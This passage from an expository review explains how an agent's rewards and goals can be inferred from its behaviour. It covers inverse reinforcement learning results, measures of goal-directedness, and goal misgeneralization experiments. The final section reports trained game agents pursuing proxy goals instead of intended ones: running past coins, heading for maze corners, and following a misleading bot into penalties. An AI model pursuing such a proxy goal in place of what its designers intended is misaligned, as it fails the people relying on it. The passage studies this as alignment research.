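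Amin and Singh's general method works in the same way. The experimenter finds the best and worst of *d* states with a knockout tournament of paired choices and then offers each remaining state against a lottery over those two. To fix every reward to within *ε*, the number of environments she needs grows only in proportion to

$$\log\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten for the lotteries. So few are needed partly because each environment tests all the states at once, and the observer sees what the agent would do in each state. The ten lottery environments alone involve nearly 10,000 choices. The experimenter also needs complete control over where each action leads, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic.

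They therefore ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls. In a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. A program chose each new maze by estimating which one would eliminate the most reward functions even if the agent's behavior there was as uninformative as possible. The researchers measured the program's largest error on any square.

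| How the program chose mazes | Largest error in any square's reward |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | More than 5 |
| 25 mazes, better of two random methods | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, each chosen in the light of earlier results | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the smaller rewards, so after random mazes the program could still be unable to tell whether a square was worth 1 or nothing. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, presumably because typical random mazes added little new information. Changing the environment many times is therefore no substitute for changing it in a way that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. However, the simulated agents were designed to act optimally, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real mice.

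An observer who cannot choose the environments may never find out the rewards, but may not need them to act well. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as finishing a parallel parking maneuver, to which the person adds unstated concerns, such as not boxing in the neighboring cars. Whenever the program does significantly worse than the person wants, the person demonstrates the right behavior. If the same task keeps coming up, the program learns nothing new about the person's concerns, but it can copy the first demonstration. Even if an opponent picks the tasks, the number of bad mistakes is at most proportional to *d*<sup>2</sup> log(*d*/*ε*), where *ε* is the loss the person will tolerate.

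### When two environments can be enough

The mouse's choice between grain and the door shows which is better but not by how much. A less consistent agent reveals more. Cao and colleagues study an agent that values some randomness in its own behavior, to a degree set by a number *λ*. In state *s* it takes action *a* with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda},$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value of the action and *V*(*s*) that of the state. Better actions are more likely, but none has a probability of zero, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. The rewards can now depend on the action as well as on the state.

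One environment still isn't enough, because the observer can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. Suppose a mouse at a junction can turn left into room A or right into room B, where the trial ends. Let *t* be the extra reward of turning left and *c* the extra value of ending up in room A. If *λ* is 1,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}=t+c.$$

If the experimenter swaps the rooms, the right side becomes *t* − *c*. Two observations then give both numbers.

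| Turns left before the swap | Turns left after the swap | *t* (turning left) | *c* (being in room A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27% | 0 | 1 |
| 73% | 73% | 1 | 0 |
| 88% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The first two mice behave identically until the swap. Telling them apart is the place-or-turn question from Tolman's cross maze, but this method can also measure a mixture, as in the bottom row.

An environment with 100 states and four actions can have 400 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behavior supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values an observer assigns to the 100 states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behavior. But if the observer sees behavior under the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, the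 rewards are known except for a constant added to all of them. Their scale is no longer arbitrary, because the observer already knows *λ*, which is in the same units as the rewards.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical test of whether two environments differ enough. With *k* actions, and superscripts for the two environments, the condition is

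$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2d-1.$$

The matrix has 2*d* columns because each state has one unknown value in each environment. Its rank is the number of independent facts that the two policies supply about those values. A rank of 2*d* − 1 leaves only the constant undetermined. For 18 states the required rank is 35, and all 100 randomly generated examples reached it. In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance of a move going astray from 20 to 40 percent was enough to reach the required rank.

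Observing an agent in more environments can't fully reveal its rewards if part of the situation changes in a way the agent can't influence. A farmer may love sunshine, but the weather doesn't depend on what she does, so a bonus for every sunny day changes none of her decisions. Rolland and colleagues show that such a bonus stays hidden however many farms and climates we observe, but that we don't need to know it to predict what she will do on other farms. According to their theorem, observing an agent in two environments is enough to predict its behavior in a third exactly when observing it in the third would reveal nothing more about its rewards. In a grid with changing winds, observing behavior under four wind patterns never revealed the full rewards but was enough to predict the best policy under any other pattern. The hidden bonus would affect the farmer's decisions, though, if she could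 move somewhere sunnier.

These results hold only if the agent pursues the same rewards in both environments and knows how each environment works. The observer must also know how both environments work, the value of *λ*, and how heavily the agent discounts the future. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealized model. They show that their results also hold for some other forms of randomness, but leave open whether any of these describes real behavior better.

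### A bad planner with the opposite goal

The most consequential assumption is that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop it and ask what behavior reveals about an agent whose rationality is unknown. The observer then has to infer a reward function *R* and also a planner *p*, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy. If the true pair produces the policy *π* = *p*(*R*), define a second planner that does what the first would do for the opposite rewards:

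$$p'(R)=p(-R).$$

Then *p*′(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. The mouse that goes to the cheese may like cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and plan as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same choice in every possible cage, so new environments cannot distinguish them, although they did distinguish the two explanations of the path to *x*.

Hershberger's chicks, most of which kept chasing their food away, show how this might arise in an experiment. One explanation is that they wanted food and always made the movement that would reach it in an ordinary runway. Another is that they wanted to keep food away and planned perfectly. Their behavior in an ordinary runway refutes the second explanation, because there they walked up to the cup and ate. But it doesn't refute a third, that they wanted to avoid food and always made the movement that would be worst for avoiding it in an ordinary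 runway. The third explanation sounds absurd, but it fits the chicks' movements as well as the first does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a reasonable preference for simplicity can't single out the true combination of planner and rewards. Some of the remaining combinations are so wrong that anyone who acted on them would serve the agent very poorly. For example, reversing both the rewards and the planner adds only two minus signs to the description. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. One might assume, for instance, that a hungry animal that eats is doing what it wants. The devaluation experiments rely on a similar assumption, that a rat that refuses a pellet no longer wants it.

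The ambiguity matters less for prediction than for helping the agent. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability. But someone choosing a treat for the mouse needs to know whether it likes cheese. Under the definition of a goal used here, cheese is the mouse's goal in both descriptions. That definition doesn't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because it assumes that what a system reliably brings about is what the system is trying to achieve.

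### A known reward and an unknown model of the world

An observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if the agent is perfectly rational and its rewards are known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize the number of patients who recover. The system has correct beliefs about how each treatment affects its current patients. The observer has seen the outcomes of both treatments and knows that the system's goal is to maximize recoveries.

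Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Two of the types have good blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two models of the world the system might have. They agree about the present patients but disagree about what happens once everyone takes the second drug.

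| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | With B | With B | With B |
| 2 | No | With B | With neither | With A |
| 3 | No | With A | With B | With A |
| 4 | Yes | With both | With both | With both |
| 5 | No | With neither | With B | With A |
| Share who recover | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

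With either model, the system chooses B for the present patients. Once everyone takes the drug, it still chooses B with the first model but switches to A with the second. Types 1 and 4 already had good blood pressure, so the drug doesn't affect them and both models must agree about them. The system has never seen the other three types with good blood pressure, so its experience doesn't restrict what it expects to happen to them.

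This allows the observer to calculate the limits of prediction. Write Δ for the share of patients that the system expects to recover with B minus the share it expects to recover with A, once everyone takes the drug. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 percent of the patients. All of them recover with B and half of them with A, which contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to Δ. The remaining 60 percent could all recover with one treatment and none with the other, so

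$$0.2-0.6=-0.4\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ 0.2+0.6=0.8.$$

The range includes negative and positive values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If a larger share *q* of the present patients had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the lower limit would be 0.5*q* − (1 − *q*). This is positive when *q* exceeds two-thirds, so the observer could then be sure that the system would choose B.

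Bellot and colleagues prove that experience in several environments narrows such ranges. The range widens if the observer knows less. In one of their calculations, it becomes −0.55 to 0.88 if the system's beliefs about its present patients may be slightly wrong, and −0.64 to 0.82 if the system is maximizing its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90 percent of the patients who really recover. If the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, Δ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the system's past behavior doesn't narrow the range.

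A surprising choice in a test environment is therefore not always evidence of a different goal. If the medical system switched to A, an observer who assumed it had the first model might conclude that it no longer cared about recovery. Cao, Rolland and their colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming the agent knows how each new environment works. An experimenter can try to make that assumption true by letting the agent explore first, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. She can also choose a change that calls for the same action under every model that fits the agent's experience.

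### Reward functions for a coin and a habit

None of the methods that recover a reward function can show that the agent was pursuing one, because they all assume it. Suppose the experimenter with the grain and the door replaces the mouse with a coin, and counts heads as staying and tails as leaving. Each toss halves the remaining interval, as each of the mouse's choices did, and after ten tosses the procedure has assigned the coin a value for grain to within 0.001. The procedure is efficient because it always sets *p* inside the remaining interval, where the earlier results don't predict the next one. But this also means it can't detect that anything is wrong, since either result is consistent with the earlier ones.

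She has to ask those questions to detect the coin. Once the mouse's choices have put *x* between 0.25 and 0.3125, she can offer it a door with an 80 percent chance of cheese. A mouse with stable preferences will go through, while a coin flip will make it stay half the time. With ten such questions, she would detect the coin with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024, but she would learn nothing more about *x*.

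Methods that use several environments at once have some checks of this kind built in. With 100 states and four actions, comparing two environments gives 400 equations for only 200 unknown values, so behavior chosen at random would almost certainly fit no reward function at all. But a fixed habit always fits if rewards can depend on actions. Suppose an agent takes each action with the same probability in every environment, wherever the action leads. Then the reward function

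$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

makes its behavior optimal everywhere. Every state has a long-run value of zero under these rewards, so the agent has no reason to care where its actions take it. The mouse in the middle row of the junction table, which turns left 73 percent of the time before and after the swap, gets a reward for turning left. By the usual standard of the cross-maze experiments, it has a habit and no goal.

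Amin and Singh allow rewards only for states, which excludes this mouse. Its usual turn leads first to room A and then to room B, so if it is optimizing at all, each room must be at least as good as the other, which means their rewards are equal and the mouse is indifferent between them. A light-following mouse would still pass if the same lamp stayed on in room A throughout, and the observer would conclude that it valued that room. To distinguish it from a mouse that pursues the room, the observer must compare the best reward function with mechanisms that have no goal.

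## Measures of whether behavior is goal-directed at all

Several researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains behavior compared with an explanation that involves no goal. The simplest such explanation is random movement.

### Progress toward a known place

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned Nagel's persistence and plasticity into numbers. To use their measures, an observer has to know where the goal is and record many paths toward it. She counts a move as good if it brings the system closer to the goal. If *G* of *N* moves are good, and a system moving at random would make a good move with probability *R*, persistence is

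$$P=\frac{G/N-R}{1-R}.$$

Random movement gives a persistence of about 0, and a path with no wrong moves gives 1. If the robot vacuum cleaner gets closer to its dock on 80 of 100 moves, and half of random moves would also do so, *R* is ½ and its persistence is 0.6. If it was driving along a wall, where two of its three possible moves led closer to the dock, *R* is ⅔ and its persistence is 0.4.

For plasticity, Nagel had asked whether a system can reach its goal from different starting points. On a line or a flat surface without boundaries, however, even a random walker eventually gets everywhere. Lee and McShea therefore ask how much longer the path becomes when the system starts farther away. They plot path length against starting distance, find the slope *S* of the line that fits best, and define plasticity as

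$$Q=\frac{1}{S}.$$

A system that always heads straight for its goal has a plasticity of 1. If each extra meter of distance from the goal adds two meters to a robot's path, the robot's plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical that attracts them, and to a person sliding a finger over a metal plate to find a hidden source of heat. The bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and their straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of their 26,303 half-second moves (52.3 percent) were toward the chemical, which gives a persistence of 0.045.

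| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the goal line was |
| Person, 40 searches | 0.09 to 0.48 up to 12 grid units away | 0.18 |

The person was most persistent within about four grid units of the source, where he could feel the heat. Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria scored low on one and high on the other, and the person did the reverse. This evidence is weak because the two tasks were so different. Only bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them counted toward plasticity. Lee and McShea expect no systematic bias from this, but it may well have excluded the longest paths and made the bacteria look more direct than they were.

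Lee and McShea do not intend either number to show whether a system has a goal. They set no cutoff and apply the measures to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. In the robot's home environment, every move toward the lamp is also a move toward the dock, so a robot that follows light would be just as persistent as one that pursues the dock.

### How well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure predictions instead of distances. An observer needs a record of the system's choices, a utility function that it might be serving, and a way to try out other policies in the same environment. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, she finds the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. These policies, *π<sub>β</sub>*,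 have the same form as the partly random ones that Cao and colleagues studied, with *β* = 1/*λ*. At *β* = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as *β* rises, the better ones become more likely. The observer then picks the *β* that best predicts what the system did, and subtracts how well random choice would have predicted it. With *k* actions available at each step, the result is the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of the system's policy *π*:

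$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{k}\Big)\Big].$$

In their main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is then also 80 percent, so the score is

$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5\approx0.19.$$

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. These scores are logarithms of the likelihood ratios used earlier for the robot. A score of 0.19 per trip means that each trip favors cheese-seeking over random movement by about 1.2 to 1 on average, and ten trips favor it by about 7 to 1.

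A mouse that always turns right scores 0 here, because it moves toward the cheese only half the time. If the cheese had always been on the right, the same mouse would have scored 0.69. The score can reveal a habit only if the environment already varies in a way that makes the habit fail. For example, if a lamp always hung over the cheese, a mouse that followed the light would get a perfect score.

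An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a class of them for the one with the highest score. She has to decide which variables these functions may depend on. If they may depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing only functions of other variables, such as where the system ends up.

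They tested the search on simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. When they enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four-square strips on two sides, an optimal agent's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well by luck. Its score for the best utility function the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent kept going to the nearest rewarded squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the reward its designers had used. An experimenter could test which description is better by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others.

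The score also depends on what kind of mistakes the observer expects. An agent that chose at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best-fitting function. This is probably because the formula assigns a low probability to serious mistakes, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### Goals against fixed mechanisms

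Random choice is an easy rival to beat. A toy car that turns right at every wall is far from random, but nobody needs a goal to explain it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with *devices*, rules that specify how a system reacts to its inputs. The observer lists possible goals and possible devices, gives each a prior weight *w*, and calculates how probable each one makes the observed path:

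$$M_g=\sum_u w_u\,P(\text{path}\mid\text{goal }u),\qquad M_d=\sum_d w_d\,P(\text{path}\mid\text{device }d).$$

If she initially considers a goal and a device equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes the best action for its goal except for occasional errors, and they average over all possible error rates. Suppose a robot moves left or right ten times, and each move is the best one for reaching a red balloon. If reaching that balloon is its goal, the path has a probability of 1/11. If there are four equally likely goals and the path is very unlikely under the other three, *M<sub>g</sub>* is about 1/44.

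The probability that devices would produce the path depends on how many separate reactions the path requires. If the robot went left all ten times with the same view ahead, the path requires only one reaction. Averaging over how reliable that reaction might be gives a probability of 1/11, which favors a device by 4 to 1. If the robot met five different views twice each and reacted consistently to each, the path requires five reactions. Each pair has a probability of 1/3, so *M<sub>d</sub>* is (1/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 1/243, and the path favors a goal by about 5.5 to 1.

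In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four balloons, each a possible goal. Its possible devices reacted only to the cell directly ahead and to the triangle's last move.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Goal | 900 to 1 |
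| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Goal | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |

The clumsy route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it was longer, so a device had to account for more moves. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. A device explained this path better than an agent with one fixed goal did. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, an agent explained it far better than a device did.

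The priors matter too. One option is to weight a description of *ℓ* bits by 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But if the devices include every possible computer program, some of them take a goal and work out the best moves. If the planning part takes 20 bits, the devices always give the path at least 1/2<sup>20</sup> of the probability that the goals give it. No amount of behavior can then raise the odds for a goal above about a million to one. Orseau and colleagues suggest that a prior could also penalize programs that take a long time to run. The comparison might then favor goals too much, since it doesn't count the time an agent spends planning, so they propose penalizing complicated goals more heavily.

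The comparison, which researchers later applied to a trained game-playing agent, also depends on which devices the observer lists. None of the devices listed for the triangle could see a distant balloon and steer toward it. If the list leaves out "drive toward the brightest light," a light-following robot at home may well look like an agent pursuing its dock. If the list includes it, both explanations predict every trip equally well, so recording more trips doesn't shift the odds from those set by the priors.

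### Whether the policy would have been different

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would have a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison might classify the rock as an agent, because "it wants to stop the water" fits what the rock does.

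Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up in the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips into the other one otherwise. Cheese is in the right square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left one otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting cheese is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7,$$

while choosing left gives it only 0.3. If the experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, or lowers *p* to 0.25 so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that pursues cheese and learns about the change should switch.

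The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or the square. She delivers the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse was going to the square only to get cheese, it now has no reason to adjust to the ice. If it wants to be in that square, it should keep adjusting.

This method needs experiments, so behavior recorded under one fixed set of conditions isn't enough to determine whether a system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but they assume, among other things, that agents always find the best policy after a change. If a mouse wants cheese but can't learn the new odds, the procedure would wrongly classify it as a non-agent, like the rock.

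The experimenter must also separate what happens in one trial, such as the mouse's move, from the conditions that govern many trials, such as the slipperiness of the ice. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify how to do this. They show that one can describe the same situation with or without separate variables for those conditions, and that the procedure finds an agent only if the description includes them.

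The result also depends on whether the change comes before or after training. Suppose engineers train a program to collect coins and then freeze its policy. If they make the coins harmful before training, the program will learn to avoid them. If they make the change after freezing the policy, the program may keep collecting coins, because nothing updates its policy. By this definition, the program and its training process together are therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally isn't. These answers don't conflict, because they are about different systems. A fixed program can still adapt if its inputs tell it about the change, as the minimax player does when someone gives it new rules.

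### A table and a thermostat

The tic-tac-toe table and an ordinary thermostat show how much the four measures differ. The results below are for the usual rule of the game and a heater that warms the room.

| Measure | Tic-tac-toe table | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and McShea | Persistent, if someone defines a distance from winning | Persistence and plasticity near 1 |
| Orseau and colleagues | Probably an agent | About even |
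| MacDermott and colleagues | High, and equal to the minimax player's score | Near the maximum |
| Kenton and colleagues | An agent only together with whoever fills it in | An agent only together with its designers |

A good thermostat would score higher on Lee and McShea's measures than the person who searched for heat, because they measure how directly a system approaches its goal, not how sophisticated it is. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting." The table is much shorter to describe as "trying to win" than by listing its moves, which takes thousands of entries. They make a similar point about the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead, since its goal can be stated in one sentence but describing it as a device would require a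 long list of numbers.

Suppose someone reverses the rule of tic-tac-toe and rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Persistence becomes strongly negative. Lee and McShea treat negative values as the result of chance, but here they would be a sign that behavior that used to produce the outcome now works against it.

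MacDermott and colleagues' score can stay the same when the game is reversed. Their formula allows *β* to be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69, just like one that always runs toward it. The new rule multiplies the value of every final board by −1, so if the table player faces an opponent who moves at random in both games, its score for winning doesn't change, even though it now usually loses. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this can be fixed by making the score negative whenever a system does worse than random. The score then distinguishes the table player from the minimax player in the reversed game.

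In Orseau and colleagues' comparison, "it is trying to win" would predict the table's moves badly under the new rule, but "it is trying to get three in a row" would predict them well. If the list includes both goals, the table may still look like an agent with a different goal. Kenton and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two players most directly, because the minimax player adapts to the new rule and the table doesn't. The other three measures can't distinguish them in the ordinary game because both players make the same moves.

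### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the observer's model, not an underlying property of the system. They point out that these measures draw on Dennett, who allows several equally good interpretations of the same behavior. A measure built on his approach therefore can't show that any one goal is the true one.

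Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples target MacDermott and colleagues' measure. In a grid without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. The same is true of a stone that wants cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that wants to reach a black hole and will end up there whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further conditions, the definition counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

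The formula gives 0 in all three cases, because it can only predict random choice when every action has the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score any behavior could get, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is only a small problem if the score measures evidence of a goal, since MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply the lack of a goal. An experimenter can look for evidence by putting cheese in the grid. The case of the stone is harder, because a measure should distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard note that a newer method for language models tries to do this by estimating ability first.

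Another counterexample has two mice that can smell the cheese and see each other's choices. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each choice depends on the other, so the standard causal diagram no longer works. Game theory can handle such cases, but the observer has to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations soon become too large. This is a serious practical limit, but goal-directedness may still be measurable. An experimenter who can keep one mouse's way of reacting fixed can treat that mouse as part of the other's environment.

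Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is a version of the problem with the frog and the pellet. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese or cheese with olives, or it might be searching for something yellow without representing cheese at all. Looking inside the system may not help, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that a different one might have succeeded. The result is also weak evidence against behavioral tests, since an experimenter could presumably tell the networks apart by giving them examples from both tasks.

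The best reply to the general objection is that a score can be relative to a stated list of goals and environments and still make predictions that anyone can check. Suppose a mouse has reached yellow cheese on 80 percent of its trips. One observer thinks it pursues cheese, and another thinks it pursues yellow things. An experimenter then puts white cheese on one side and yellow wax on the other, and the mouse goes to the cheese on 16 of 20 trips. If both observers predicted that the mouse would be as reliable as before, the result favors cheese by

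$$\frac{0.8^{16}\times0.2^{4}}{0.2^{16}\times0.8^{4}}=4^{12}\approx 17\text{ million to }1.$$

Once the observers have chosen their descriptions, they have no control over the result, provided they keep the figure of 80 percent from the home environment. If each observer refitted *β* to the new trips, both goals would score 0.19 per trip, because "avoids yellow" predicts these choices exactly as well as "seeks cheese."

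MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changes in the environment may separate true goals, which continue to predict behavior, from spurious ones that only happened to fit. They leave that extension of their measure to future work. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the scores in suitable settings. But they would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and study how patterns such as persistence arise, without first deciding what the goal is.

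The reply still leaves observers some choices. The goals "cheese" and "cheese or cream cheese" will score the same until someone offers the mouse cream cheese, and no one can test the mouse with every possible object. Observers who average over different environments may also report different scores for the same mouse, but each can calculate the other's score if they share their records.

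## Game-playing agents whose training cues are moved

AI researchers have trained programs to steer a cartoon mouse toward a piece of cheese and then moved the cheese. Such programs are convenient to test because the researchers set the reward, know which levels the program was trained on, and can stop it from learning during the test.

### How reward shapes a policy

In these experiments the policy is a neural network, a program with up to millions of adjustable numbers. It takes the picture on the screen as its input and produces a probability for each possible move. At first it moves almost at random. After each batch of games, a training algorithm changes the numbers, written together as *w*. In the simplest version, it changes them in proportion to

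$$\sum_t r_{\ge t}\,\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the move the policy made in situation *s<sub>t</sub>*, *r*<sub>≥*t*</sub> is the reward it collected from then on, and ∇<sub>*w*</sub> marks the direction of change that makes the move more likely. Moves that came before a lot of reward therefore become more common.

Many agents have two outputs. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted.

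The reward influences the policy only through these adjustments. The minimax player takes the rules of tic-tac-toe as an input, but these networks usually have no input that specifies what earns a reward. If two policies make the same moves throughout training, they earn the same reward, so nothing in the training favors the one the designers intended.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stayed competent in a changed game but headed for the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the screen and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin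 elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ran on to the end of the level.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, often missing the coin |
| Maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
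| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The gem result leaves out mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward did not settle which they wanted. In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward.

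An agent that runs to the end of a level will pick up some coins on the way, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained the same kind of agent and tested it on 50,000 levels, where it got the coin 59.1 percent of the time. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving or jumping to the right got it 55.5 percent of the time. With so many levels the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain it. In one level, with the coin in view behind it, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

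Langosco and colleagues instead compared how often their agent missed the coin with how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its moves.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent miss far fewer coins, and more randomization helped further. In the maze, the researchers instead placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

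### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns little reward in the test environment but still acts in a goal-directed way, which they judge by Orseau and colleagues' comparison between goals and devices. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the system's behavior fit some goal other than the intended one, and add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. They provisionally call a system capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch.

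Suppose the coin agent can't distinguish a coin in the middle of a level from the background, but still runs competently to the end. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralization, while under Shah and colleagues' it would be a capability failure. The same question arose about an animal that walks past sweet berries because it can't tell them from poisonous ones.

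Armstrong and colleagues' attempt to repair the coin agent provides some evidence that it could quickly learn to fetch the coin. Their software compared pictures from the new levels with pictures of rewarded moments in training, then proposed two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end, and a person could choose between them. With the coin reward chosen, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels after another 100,000 training steps, a two-thousandth of its original training. However, the software is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the improvement came from the agent's existing abilities.

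Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and collected so many penalties that it scored lower than it would have by standing still.

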